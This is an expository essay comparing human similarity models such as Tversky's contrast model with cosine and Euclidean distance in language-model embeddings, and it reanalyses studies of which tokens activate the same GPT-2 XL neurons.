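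In 1996, Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal found a small asymmetry when each person rated only one direction. Aguilar and Medin repeated the study with the same countries and procedure, and found a difference of less than a tenth of a point. A much larger project, Klein and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018), retested 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, giving each test to about half of its 125 samples. An online atlas of replications lists the project's attempt to repeat Tversky and Gati's study as a failure, with an overall effect near zero and in the opposite direction. Pooling the results could hide some asymmetries, because which country is more prominent may depend on where a participant lives. Even so, a general tendency to rate less prominent things as more similar to prominent ones than the reverse should have appeared in a sample of this size.

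Tversky himself wrote that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Later evidence suggests that it is usually a good approximation for similarity ratings.

### Why people prefer one order

If the ratings hardly differ, something else must explain why people so strongly prefer one wording. On the usual reading of Tversky's model, people choose the order in which the two things seem more similar. By the same logic, they should reverse the order when they say the things are different. Someone who prefers "North Korea is similar to China" should also prefer "China is different from North Korea".

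Bowdle and Medin tested this with 40 students and 32 pairs. Half of the students compared statements of similarity and half compared statements of difference, marking on a six-point scale which order was more natural and how strongly they preferred it. The average preference for making the prominent item the referent was 4.77 for similarity and 4.03 for difference, where 3.5 was the midpoint. The students preferred the same order in both cases, but less strongly for difference.

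Bowdle and Medin conclude that prominent items serve as reference points. "a is like b" describes a in relation to b, so it is more informative when b is the better reference point. People can prefer this order without first judging which direction is more similar. When similarity ratings do differ between the two orders, Bowdle and Medin suggest that people carry properties over from the reference point to the other item, which makes the two seem more alike.

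They also asked a separate group of students how similar the two items were to each other. If α and β are equal for this question and their sum stays the same, the contrast model predicts a rating halfway between the two directional ratings, at about 10.4. The average was 11.42, close to the 11.02 for the preferred direction and significantly above the 9.84 for the reverse. This suggests that people compare the less prominent item with the more prominent one even when the question has no direction. The contrast model could still fit the result if distinctive features had less weight overall in the undirected question.

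### Distance plus local density

The failures to find asymmetric ratings weaken the case against geometric models, but the confusion data still need an explanation. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed one that keeps distance and adds the crowding around each object. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, gives a simple form of her model. With my letters changed to avoid Tversky's α and β, it is

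d′(a,b) = d(a,b) + uD(a) + wD(b),

where d is an ordinary symmetric distance, D(a) is the density around a, such as the number of other objects within a certain radius, and u and w are positive weights. Reversing the comparison and subtracting gives

d′(a,b) − d′(b,a) = (u − w)(D(a) − D(b)).

Suppose a and b are 3 apart, a has four close neighbours and b has one. If u = 0.3 weights the subject's neighbours and w = 0.1 weights the other object's, the dissimilarity is 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.3 when a is the subject and 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.7 when b is. The formula has the same form as the contrast model's asymmetry, with crowding replacing salience. An object's dissimilarity to itself can also vary, so the formula violates minimality as well as symmetry.

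Krumhansl's evidence came from existing data, including Rothkopf's Morse signals, where pairs with large asymmetries in confusion also differed in density. Corter objected that she had often estimated density from the same confusions it was meant to explain. Density was also hard to separate from other properties. For example, it correlated at 0.77 with the number of shared features across pairs of digits in one data set.

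He therefore varied density directly. In his first experiment, two groups of students rated the similarity of ellipses. Both groups saw the same nine, but one group also saw three near copies of one ellipse, and the other saw three near copies of a different one. If crowding increases dissimilarity, an ellipse should seem less similar to the rest when it has near copies. It did not, and experiments with faces and letter-like figures gave the same result. In all three experiments, items with near copies were rated slightly more similar to the rest. In two further experiments, density did not significantly affect how often people mistook different figures or letters for the same one.

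Only the sixth experiment showed an effect. Participants saw one letter briefly and tried to pick it from a list of six. They answered E less often when the list included F and P, which both resemble E. The density around the letter on the screen had no detectable effect. Corter concluded that the similar letters draw answers away from E without changing its perceived similarity. A second Scandinavian country takes first choices away from Sweden in much the same way in the experiment that Evers and Lakens repeated. Corter's results do not rule out an effect of the many other letters or countries that people already know, since he varied only what they saw during the experiment.

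### Symmetric similarity with a bias for each item

Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetric data often reflect properties of single items. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, sets out the model he used, which Eric Holman had proposed in 1979:

p(a,b) = F[s(a,b) + r(a) + c(b)].

Here p(a,b) is the observed rating or confusion rate, s is a symmetric similarity, r(a) is a bias for a in the first role, c(b) is a bias for b in the second role, and F is any increasing function.

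A related model of letter identification shows how such a bias works. The probability that people answer b is proportional to the similarity between b and the letter shown, multiplied by a bias towards b. Suppose E and F are the only options, each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to the other, and people favour E by a factor of 2. When F appears, they answer E with probability 0.4 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.29. When E appears, they answer F with probability 0.2 / (2 + 0.2) = 0.09. The first error is about three times as likely as the second, although the similarity is the same in both directions.

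The contrast model belongs to the same family if f is additive. Replacing f(A−B) with f(A) − f(A∩B), and f(B−A) with f(B) − f(A∩B), gives

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one object. For the toy train and the real train, this form gives 3.4 and 1.6, as before. Cosine similarity with a suitable bias added for each token in each role could produce the same asymmetries. Asymmetric judgments alone therefore do not show that a feature model is better than a geometric one.

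### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Some patterns would rule out the whole family. In Holman's model, p(a,b) is greater than p(b,a) exactly when

c(b) − r(b) > c(a) − r(a).

The direction of every asymmetry thus depends only on a single number for each item. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must also be more similar to c than c is to a. A cycle, in which c is more similar to a than a is to c, would contradict the bias model, the contrast model with an additive f that stays the same for all pairs, and Krumhansl's model with fixed densities. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky discussed asymmetries that item biases cannot describe.

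A better fit to existing data does little to decide between models in this family. Tversky explained the Morse confusions by the length of the signals, Krumhansl explained them by density, and Nosofsky fitted them with item biases. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful. In one that Johannesson reanalysed, researchers used payoffs to encourage people to underestimate the loudness of sounds. Such payoffs can make confusions asymmetric without changing the sounds or their similarity, which would point to a bias in the answers. An asymmetry that stayed the same across payoffs and tasks, and grew when a researcher made one object more salient, would favour Tversky's explanation.

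Johannesson had six people rate all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries, and multiplied a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the referent's prominence, or salience, to the subject's. This reduced the average relative error from 0.15 to 0.04. But he estimated prominence from the same ratings, and a model with more parameters can usually fit the same data more closely. Aguilar and Medin measured prominence separately, and their measures did not predict the asymmetries.

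### Comparing structures instead of lists

All these models give each object the same properties in every comparison. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, argue that the comparison itself determines what counts as shared or distinctive. In one example, a robot arm repairs a car in the first picture, and a man repairs a robot arm in the second. A viewer can match the two robot arms, or match the robot arm that does the repairing with the man. The differences between the pictures depend on this choice. Markman and Gentner call this process structural alignment. People look for a consistent set of one-to-one matches between the parts of two things and between the relations among those parts.

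Alignment creates two kinds of difference. A police car carries suspects and an ambulance carries patients, which is an alignable difference because suspects and patients fill the same role. The weapons usually found in a police car are a nonalignable difference because an ambulance has nothing that corresponds to them.

To test the distinction between alignable and nonalignable differences, Markman and Gentner had 32 students list what 40 pairs of words had in common or how they differed. Another 22 students rated the pairs for similarity. On average, the students listed 6.6 commonalities for similar pairs and 2.8 for dissimilar ones. They also listed more alignable differences for similar pairs, 4.1 compared with 3.3, but fewer nonalignable ones, 0.6 compared with 2.1. The total number of differences hardly changed. If people compared two independent lists of features, similar pairs should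 have had fewer differences of both kinds.

Alignment alone does not make similarity asymmetric, because matching a to b pairs the same parts as matching b to a. Order can matter if people then carry properties from the referent over to the subject, as Bowdle and Medin suggest. The larger problem for the contrast model is that it subtracts distinctive features whether or not they have a counterpart in the other item. When Markman and Gentner predicted similarity ratings from the numbers of commonalities, alignable differences (those with a counterpart) and nonalignable differences, the weights were 0.75, −0.06 and −0.22 respectively.

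## Where cosine and Euclidean distance mislead among token embeddings

Human judgments are only weak grounds for replacing a symmetric measure. A better reason might be that cosine and Euclidean distance often give poor neighbours among a language model's own vectors. This happens mostly because of how training arranges those vectors, and feature matching would remove only some of the causes.

### A direction that all tokens share

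If token vectors pointed in random directions, the average cosine between two of them would be close to zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured this average in the input embeddings of six models and found values from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.45 in the small model SmolLM2-135M. An average well above zero means the vectors share a component.

In the toy model, adding (0, 10) to every token embedding raises the cosine between *juice* and *cup* from −0.32 to 0.90. Every dot product with the neuron's reading weights k = (2, 1) rises by 10, so *juice* still ranks first and *coffee* second. But the token with the highest cosine with k changes from *tea* to *juice*, and the token with the smallest distance from k changes from *coffee* to *juice*. Distances between tokens stay the same because every token shifts by the same vector.

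Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace the shared component to the way models learn. At each training step, the output embedding of token i moves in proportion to

(δ_i − p_i) h,

where h is the final running vector, p_i is the probability the model gave to the token, and δ_i is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The correct token moves towards h and the others move away from it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the moves add up to zero, and under plain gradient descent the average embedding stays where it was. Most language models learn with Adam, an algorithm that enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small. Those of rare tokens are small, so rare tokens take larger steps, the moves no longer cancel, and the average drifts. Rare tokens are seldom correct, so most of their steps lead away from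 h. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), they end up close together whatever they mean.

In GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average token embedding was 63% to 82% as long as a typical one. If all embeddings had the same length, the average cosine would be the square of that ratio, 0.40 to 0.67. The cosines correlated only 0.03 to 0.16 with people's ratings of word similarity. Training with a version of Adam that used the same step scale for every token raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.58. The larger models in *Kronecker Embeddings* had much lower average cosines, so the problem may be milder in them. Even so, a cosine of 0.4 between two tokens that activate the same GPT-2 XL neuron means little without the average for random pairs.

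The contrast model would keep a component shared by all tokens from affecting the ranking, because a feature that every token has changes every token's score by the same amount, whether or not the neuron has it. Under the ratio model, such a feature can change the ranking. Subtracting the average vector also removes the shared component, and it doesn't require features. Asymmetry is irrelevant here because the component is the same for every token.

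### A few dimensions that dominate the score

Cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖), so a dimension with very large values can dominate the total. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found such dimensions in the hidden states of four 12-layer models. In the last layer of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension had an average value of 180, while values in the others typically varied by less than 1. Two vectors that both have 180 in that dimension and unrelated values in the other 767 have a cosine of about 0.99.

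In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed those dimensions, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. For GPT-2's input embeddings, the same test gave 99.6%. Dominant dimensions therefore distort cosine similarity mainly when a researcher looks up the neighbours of a whole residual stream vector.

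Setting these dimensions to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions, which suggests that cosine was mostly measuring something the model hardly used. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer models help predict frequent words. Removing them may make the neighbours easier to read but hide part of what the vector does.

A yes-or-no feature has the same weight however large the underlying value, so feature matching would limit the influence of any one dimension. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector has a similar effect, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought similarities closer to human ratings in every layer of all four models. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, worked better still in most layers. Making the measure asymmetric would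 not help, because the same dimension dominates in both directions.

### Word frequency and vector length

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosine similarity with expert judgments of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The study used about 5,400 sentence pairs and took the word's vectors from BERT, an older language model. A cosine above 0.8, the threshold that best fitted the training examples, counted as "same meaning". For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

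The likely reason is that BERT's vectors for a frequent word are more spread out than those for a rare word. Zhou and colleagues took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the ten vectors. The radius correlated 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. As the ball grows, a smaller part of it lies within a fixed angle of another vector. They work this argument out only for two dimensions, and it cannot apply to a model's table of token embeddings, because each token has a single vector there.

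A token's frequency affects both the direction and the length of its embedding. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) noted that words of similar frequency get higher cosines than their meanings justify. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam, frequent tokens had shorter vectors, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.66. With their modified version of Adam, frequent tokens had longer vectors, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.87. Among vectors with the same positive cosine, the dot product ranks longer ones higher, so the choice of training algorithm can determine whether it favours rare or frequent tokens.

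Tversky listed frequency as one factor in a feature's salience, and in his model salient objects are more similar to themselves. Two uses of a frequent word would therefore score higher, which would correct the underestimate in BERT's cosines. The effect on two different words is less clear, because a frequent word may also have more distinctive features. The gain would probably be small in any case. When Zhou and colleagues predicted human similarity ratings from cosine and other measures, adding frequency raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this corrects the underestimate.

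### Hubs

Some tokens are among the nearest neighbours of many others. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, distances between random points tend to be nearly equal. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. None is below 20, and most are around 25. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is then slightly closer to almost all of them, so it is a nearest neighbour of many of them.

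Nielsen and colleagues defined a hub as an item that is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They compared the output embeddings of five models using Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, which gives the same ranking as cosine.

| Model | Hubs | Most lists on which one token appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 |
| Llama-3-8B | 157 | 9,633 |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 |
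| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 |

Most of the top hubs were junk, such as padding markers, long runs of spaces, fragments of code and the token "madeupword0000". Near-equal distances cannot be the whole explanation, since in three of the models some distances between tokens were close to zero.

Hubs also appear when the model compares a running vector with every output embedding, but these are frequent tokens like *the* and the comma, and they are often correct. On one dataset, Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not. A frequent word on a list of promoted tokens may therefore reflect something the neuron really does. Nielsen and colleagues did not compare tokens with neuron weights, so their counts do not show how many neuron lists contain junk.

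Hubs make neighbourhoods one-sided even when the measure is symmetric. The largest hub in OPT is on the nearest-neighbour lists of 17,868 tokens, but its own list has only ten places, so at least 17,858 of those tokens are not on it. Human similarity data also contain such focal items. An asymmetric measure would not necessarily remove this pattern.

A correction has to lower the scores of hubs on every list. For a neuron and a token, cross-domain similarity local scaling, one of the methods Nielsen and colleagues mention, doubles their cosine, then subtracts the neuron's average cosine with its nearest tokens and the token's average cosine with its nearest neurons. Krumhansl's model of human judgments similarly adds the crowding around each of two objects to the distance between them.

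The contrast model could also create hubs. Suppose a neuron's features weigh 5 in total, θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. A junk token with no features scores −2.5. Another token shares a feature of weight 1 with the neuron and has other features weighing 5 in total. It scores 1 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −3.5, so the junk token ranks higher. The ratio model avoids this by scoring the junk token 0 and the other token 0.18.

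### Coordinates that training leaves free

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that, in linear models that recommend items to users, cosine can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Such a model learns one matrix for users and another for items, and predicts from the dot products of their rows. If every user's value in one dimension is doubled and every item's value in that dimension is halved, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change.

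The toy model can show the effect on a neuron's nearest tokens if we multiply the second coordinate of every token embedding by 3 and divide the second coordinate of k by 3.

| Token | Dot product with k, before and after | Cosine with k before | Cosine with k after |
|---|---|---|---|
| juice | 8 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| coffee | 6 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| tea | 2.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| cup | 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

*Juice* replaces *tea* at the top, although the neuron's dot product with every token is the same as before.

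Whether training leaves the scale of each dimension free depends on its objective. Steck and colleagues examined two objectives. The first penalizes large values only in the product of the two matrices, which leaves the scales free, and one permissible choice of scales gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. The second penalizes large values in each matrix separately, which makes the cosines unique and therefore reproducible, though not necessarily meaningful. Steck and colleagues expected similar problems in deep networks but did not demonstrate them.

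If a language model has separate input and output embeddings, its weights can be changed in ways that alter the cosines between output embeddings but leave all predictions the same. For example, the model's final rescaling multiplies each dimension of the running vector by a learned weight, so doubling one of these weights and halving that dimension in every output embedding cancel out. A researcher can remove this particular ambiguity by multiplying the learned weights into the output embeddings. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that predictions stay the same if one adds the same vector to every output embedding, or if one applies any invertible linear transformation to the output embeddings and changes the running vectors to match.

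Two replies to Steck and colleagues reach different conclusions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that the freedom disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1, and concludes that the problem is how embeddings are trained. The proof doesn't apply to typical language models, whose token vectors differ in length. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends using quantities that don't depend on the coordinates. A neuron's dot product with a token is one such quantity if both vectors change together as they do in the toy model.

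Feature matching avoids the problem only if its features are also independent of the coordinates. If a token has a feature when its second coordinate is above 2, then in the toy model only *cup* has the feature before the change of coordinates, but *coffee* has it too afterwards. If a token instead has the feature when its dot product with k is above 5, *juice* and *coffee* have it both before and after. Letting the order of comparison matter does not remove the dependence on coordinates.

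### Odd tokens near the centre

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they report that the same strange tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing at the centres of otherwise sensible groups. They also had trouble getting the models to repeat these tokens. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, the smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of 85 strange tokens but 82 of 100 ordinary words.

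The odd tokens were among those closest to the average of all embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, but among the furthest from it in GPT-2 XL. Rumbelow and Watkins also looked up the nearest tokens by cosine for a few unusual words and got lists full of odd tokens. Almost any other token had a similar list, so the odd tokens on a word's list were not evidence that they were connected to that word.

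Several of these tokens are usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. According to the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp*, the names were probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the model, so the model had almost no chance to learn what they meant. One commenter adds that GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so training still pushed these tokens away from running vectors because they were never the correct next token.

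The problem also occurs outside the GPT family. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that most such tokens lie close together in the embedding space of Llama 2. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes automatic methods for finding badly trained tokens in many models from the embedding weights and vocabulary settings. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes a related fault in models that produce one vector per sentence. Certain tokens seem to pull sentence vectors towards a dominant direction, although this explanation is still a conjecture.

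A researcher using any similarity measure can remove badly trained tokens before ranking the rest. Features based on a token's spelling might make the ranking worse, since they could match a username to a neuron even though the model never learned the name.

### Learned prompts that resemble unrelated text

Developers can optimise a series of vectors and feed them to the model in place of the token embeddings of a written prompt. Khashabi and colleagues, in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), tried to interpret such learned prompts through their nearest tokens. For almost any text, even the description of a contradictory task, they could find a prompt that solved the original task while its nearest tokens spelled out that text. Its accuracy was within 2% of the best learned prompt of the same size, and the loss was smaller in larger models.

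Each token is the nearest neighbour of every vector in some region of the space, and these regions are presumably large enough to contain vectors with very different effects. Changing the measure would move the boundaries, but many vectors would still share each nearest token, so neither the feature matching nor the asymmetry in Tversky's model would solve the problem.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts. Nobody trains a neuron to have misleading neighbours, so the experiment shows that misleading neighbours are possible, but not how common they are. Other findings about learned prompts are mixed. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some prompts had readable neighbours, though these were generic and only broadly related to the task. It also cites work from 2023 that disputes whether such prompts behave like words.

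### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the average embedding from every token's embedding, which removes the shared component, but the nearest neighbours can still be uninformative. *Kronecker Embeddings* centred the input embeddings of its six models and looked up the five nearest tokens for each of 20 words. Just under half of these neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. For *run*, DeepSeek-V3's nearest tokens were all versions of *run*, with no *runner* or *running*. Feature matching would probably rank these versions highly too, since they share nearly all their features.

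Centring can also misrepresent a neuron. The rescaling before a feed-forward layer applies to the whole running vector, including any component that all tokens share, so a prediction of which bare token embedding activates a neuron most should include that component. On the output side, centring does not change the ranking by dot product, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount.

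Whitening goes further. It transforms the centred vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two dimensions are correlated. Park, Choe and Veitch arrived at a form of it from a requirement about meaning. If two concepts can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, their directions should be at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses their measure, the causal inner product, which adjusts for the covariance matrix Σ of the output embeddings:

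⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w.

This is the same as multiplying both vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and taking an ordinary dot product. It also answers the objection about free coordinates. If an invertible matrix M transforms every output embedding, Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and the new score is

(Mu)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Mw) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w,

which is the old one. The similarity of two tokens then no longer depends on the coordinates in which training happened to leave them. The algebra doesn't guarantee that people will find the neighbours more sensible. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy* cites evidence that spreading vectors more evenly does not consistently improve results on language tasks.

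Whitening the output embeddings can change their cosines with a neuron's writing weights v, but it doesn't change which tokens the neuron promotes most. The writing weights are in the same space as the running vectors, so they need the opposite transformation, which keeps their dot product with each output embedding the same.

### Comparing with words in context

Krojer and colleagues compare vectors with words in sentences instead of a fixed vocabulary. Their method, LatentLens, runs a language model on nearly three million image captions and stores running vectors from eight layers. To interpret a new vector, it finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns their words and captions. For an image patch showing a tower, it might return *clocks* from "stone tower with gold clocks".

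LatentLens was tested on 15 models that process both images and text, where the vectors to interpret come from image patches. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted each patch, and its judgments agreed substantially with people's. On average, it found 68% of the patches interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% using the input embeddings and 24% using the logit lens. Changing the vectors used for comparison can therefore matter a great deal, even if the measure is still cosine similarity, which is symmetric.

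The same problems can recur, however. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that LatentLens's weak results in three of the models came from hubs, a few stored vectors that were nearest to most patches whatever the image showed. Standardising each dimension removed the hubs and kept roughly 50% to 80% of patches interpretable in all layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reran LatentLens on four models and found that its own method did equally well or better.

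For a neuron's reading weights k, this approach gives the familiar list of the neuron's top-activating tokens in that collection of text. A simple neuron activates more on running vectors that have a higher cosine with k, so the nearest stored vectors from its own layer are the ones that activate it most.

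## Whether tokens that activate the same neuron resemble one another

A list of top-activating tokens is easiest to interpret if the tokens have something in common. Pichat and colleagues tested whether they do in GPT-2 XL by measuring the cosine similarity between tokens on the same neuron's list. The similarity was fairly low, though somewhat higher among the most strongly activating tokens. A neuron's geometry predicts both results, whatever the neuron responds to.

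### Neighbours in activation rank

For each neuron in the first two layers, Pichat and colleagues sorted the hundred top-activating tokens by average activation and computed the cosine similarity between each token and the next, using GPT-2 XL's input embeddings. They reasoned that if a neuron represents a category, tokens that belong to that category to a similar degree should resemble each other.

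The cosines averaged 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. They varied widely within each neuron. In the first layer, the least similar pair on a list scored 0.06 on average and the most similar 0.82. Many adjacent tokens had the same average activation to two decimal places, about 47 pairs per neuron in the first layer and 35 in the second. The cosines of these pairs averaged 0.375 and 0.406, so tokens with equal activation were no more similar than average.

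The token list for one second-layer neuron mixes alcohol, sweets and countries, and the three groups overlap in activation. *Denmark*, *vanilla* and *Switzerland* all have an average activation of about 2.25, and *alcohol* and *sweets* both average about 1.66. The list also includes *whiskey*, *pubs*, *tobacco*, *caramel*, *cocoa*, *Croatia* and *Finland*.

Two tokens with a low cosine can still have something in common, however. For one first-layer neuron, the pairs with unusually low cosines include *delet* and *listens*, *behaves* and *adop*, and *convin* and *begins*. The whole words are third-person verbs and the fragments are the beginnings of verbs, so a person can see a pattern that the cosines don't reflect.

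Pichat and colleagues concluded that closeness in activation and closeness in meaning are largely independent, but one of their tests could hardly have failed. They found that, for every neuron, the average similarity of equally activating pairs was below the third quartile, the value that only a quarter of the neuron's adjacent pairs exceed. The average of a random half of the pairs would nearly always be below it too. All adjacent tokens also have similar activations, so the comparison needs pairs from further apart on the list.

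Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) later reported results in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* from which the third quartile for all pairs on a neuron's list can be calculated. This quartile averages 0.475 in the first layer and 0.499 in the second, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 for adjacent pairs. Being close in activation therefore adds almost nothing to similarity, as they had concluded.

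### Higher similarity at the top of the list

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, used the same lists to test whether similarity depends on how strongly the tokens activate the neuron. They averaged the cosines at each rank over all neurons in a layer. From the least activating of the hundred tokens upward, the average rose slowly for 40 ranks, faster for the next 40 and steeply after that. It reached 0.48 in the first layer and 0.55 in the second.

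The trend was weak within individual neurons, and someone reading a single neuron's list would hardly notice it. The rank correlation between activation and cosine averaged only 0.10 in the first layer, where it was significant in 33% of neurons, and 0.13 in the second, where it was significant in 40%. The average cosine rose from 0.364 for the 21 least activating pairs to 0.417 for the 21 most activating pairs in the first layer, and from 0.393 to 0.459 in the second. The curve looks much smoother because each point averages 6,400 neurons, which cancels most of the variation.

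To explain why the tokens that activate a neuron most are more alike, Pichat and colleagues assume that the neuron combines several narrower categories from neurons in the layer before. A token with moderate activation belongs to one of these categories, so its neighbour in the activation ranking may belong to another. A token with very high activation belongs to several at once, and few meanings fit such a combination.

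For example, suppose three categories correspond to three directions at right angles, and the neuron's reading weights are (1, 1, 1). The tokens (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which belong to one category each, both have a cosine of 0.58 with the weights and a cosine of 0 with each other. The tokens (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which belong to two categories each, both have a cosine of 0.82 with the weights and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The explanation is therefore consistent with the results, but the same pattern can arise without any categories.

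### What equal activation says about two tokens

Suppose the reading weights k and two token vectors s and t all have length 1, and both tokens have the same cosine c with k. Each token vector then has a part along k and a part at right angles to it:

s = c k + √(1 − c²) p

t = c k + √(1 − c²) q

Here p and q have length 1 and are at right angles to k. Multiplying the two lines gives

s · t = c² + (1 − c²)(p · q).

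Since p · q can range from −1 to 1, the cosine between the tokens can range from 2c² − 1 to 1. If p and q are unrelated, so that p · q averages zero, the cosine averages c².

| Cosine of each token with the weights | Lowest possible cosine between the tokens | Average if p and q are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
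| 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The two tokens are certain to have a cosine of at least 0.5 with each other only if c, their cosine with the neuron's weights, is at least √0.75, or about 0.87, which is a very close match. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√1600 = 0.025, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 with the weights is therefore already strong, yet two tokens that both reach it can point in almost opposite directions, because the neuron reduces each token's 1,600 numbers to one and ignores all other differences between them.

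Tokens that activate a neuron equally should not be especially similar to one another either. If the parts of their vectors at right angles to the neuron's weights, k, are unrelated, two tokens whose cosines with k are c₁ and c₂ will have a cosine of c₁ × c₂ with each other on average. A token at 0.3 therefore has an average cosine of 0.09 with other tokens at 0.3, but 0.12 with tokens at 0.4. On average, it is more similar to tokens that activate the neuron more strongly than to those that activate it equally.

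The same formula predicts a rise at high activations. If p · q averages r, the average cosine between tokens with the same c is

r + c²(1 − r),

which increases with c as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.35, raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the average from 0.357 to 0.409. The increase of 0.052 is about as large as the 0.053 that Pichat and colleagues found between the bottom and top pairs in the first layer. These values of r and c are only illustrative, because the studies do not include the tokens' cosines with the weights. But the rise alone is no evidence that a neuron combines several categories.

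The formula applies to random directions as well as to trained neurons. A useful control would be to replace each neuron's weights with a random vector, collect the hundred tokens that activate it most, and compute the same cosines. If the results matched those for real neurons, the cosines would reflect the geometry of the embeddings rather than what the neurons had learned.

### How similar random tokens are

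Pichat and colleagues call an average cosine similarity of 0.38 low because it is well below the maximum of 1. The more relevant comparison is with random pairs of tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) uses this baseline, but the studies of GPT-2 XL neurons don't. They do report cosines for the same first-layer pairs in three other embedding models, where the averages were 0.53 to 0.57. The same tokens can therefore seem fairly similar or rather dissimilar, depending on the embeddings.

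*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports an average cosine over all pairs of input embeddings of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.31 for GPT-2 medium. If GPT-2 XL were similar, tokens on the same neuron's list would be only slightly more alike than random ones.

The average cosine between input embeddings may differ between GPT-2 XL and the smaller GPT-2 models. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the output vectors that four GPT-2 models produced for the words of one sentence. The cosines were above 0.90 in the small and medium models, but the vectors pointed in much more varied directions in the large and XL models. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that the running vectors of GPT-2 large and XL share little common direction at first, and more after a few layers. Neither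 study measured the input embeddings, but both show that GPT-2 XL can differ greatly from its smaller relatives. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the surroundings of a given token have a similar number of dimensions across the GPT-2 family, but the average cosines could still differ.

The least similar pair of adjacent tokens on a first-layer list has a cosine of 0.06 on average. In the smallest GPT-2, where Luisto found a standard deviation of 0.054, that would be almost four standard deviations below the average for random pairs. GPT-2 XL's embeddings therefore probably have a lower average cosine or a much wider spread than the smallest model's. If the average were close to zero, 0.38 would be good evidence that tokens on the same list resemble one another.

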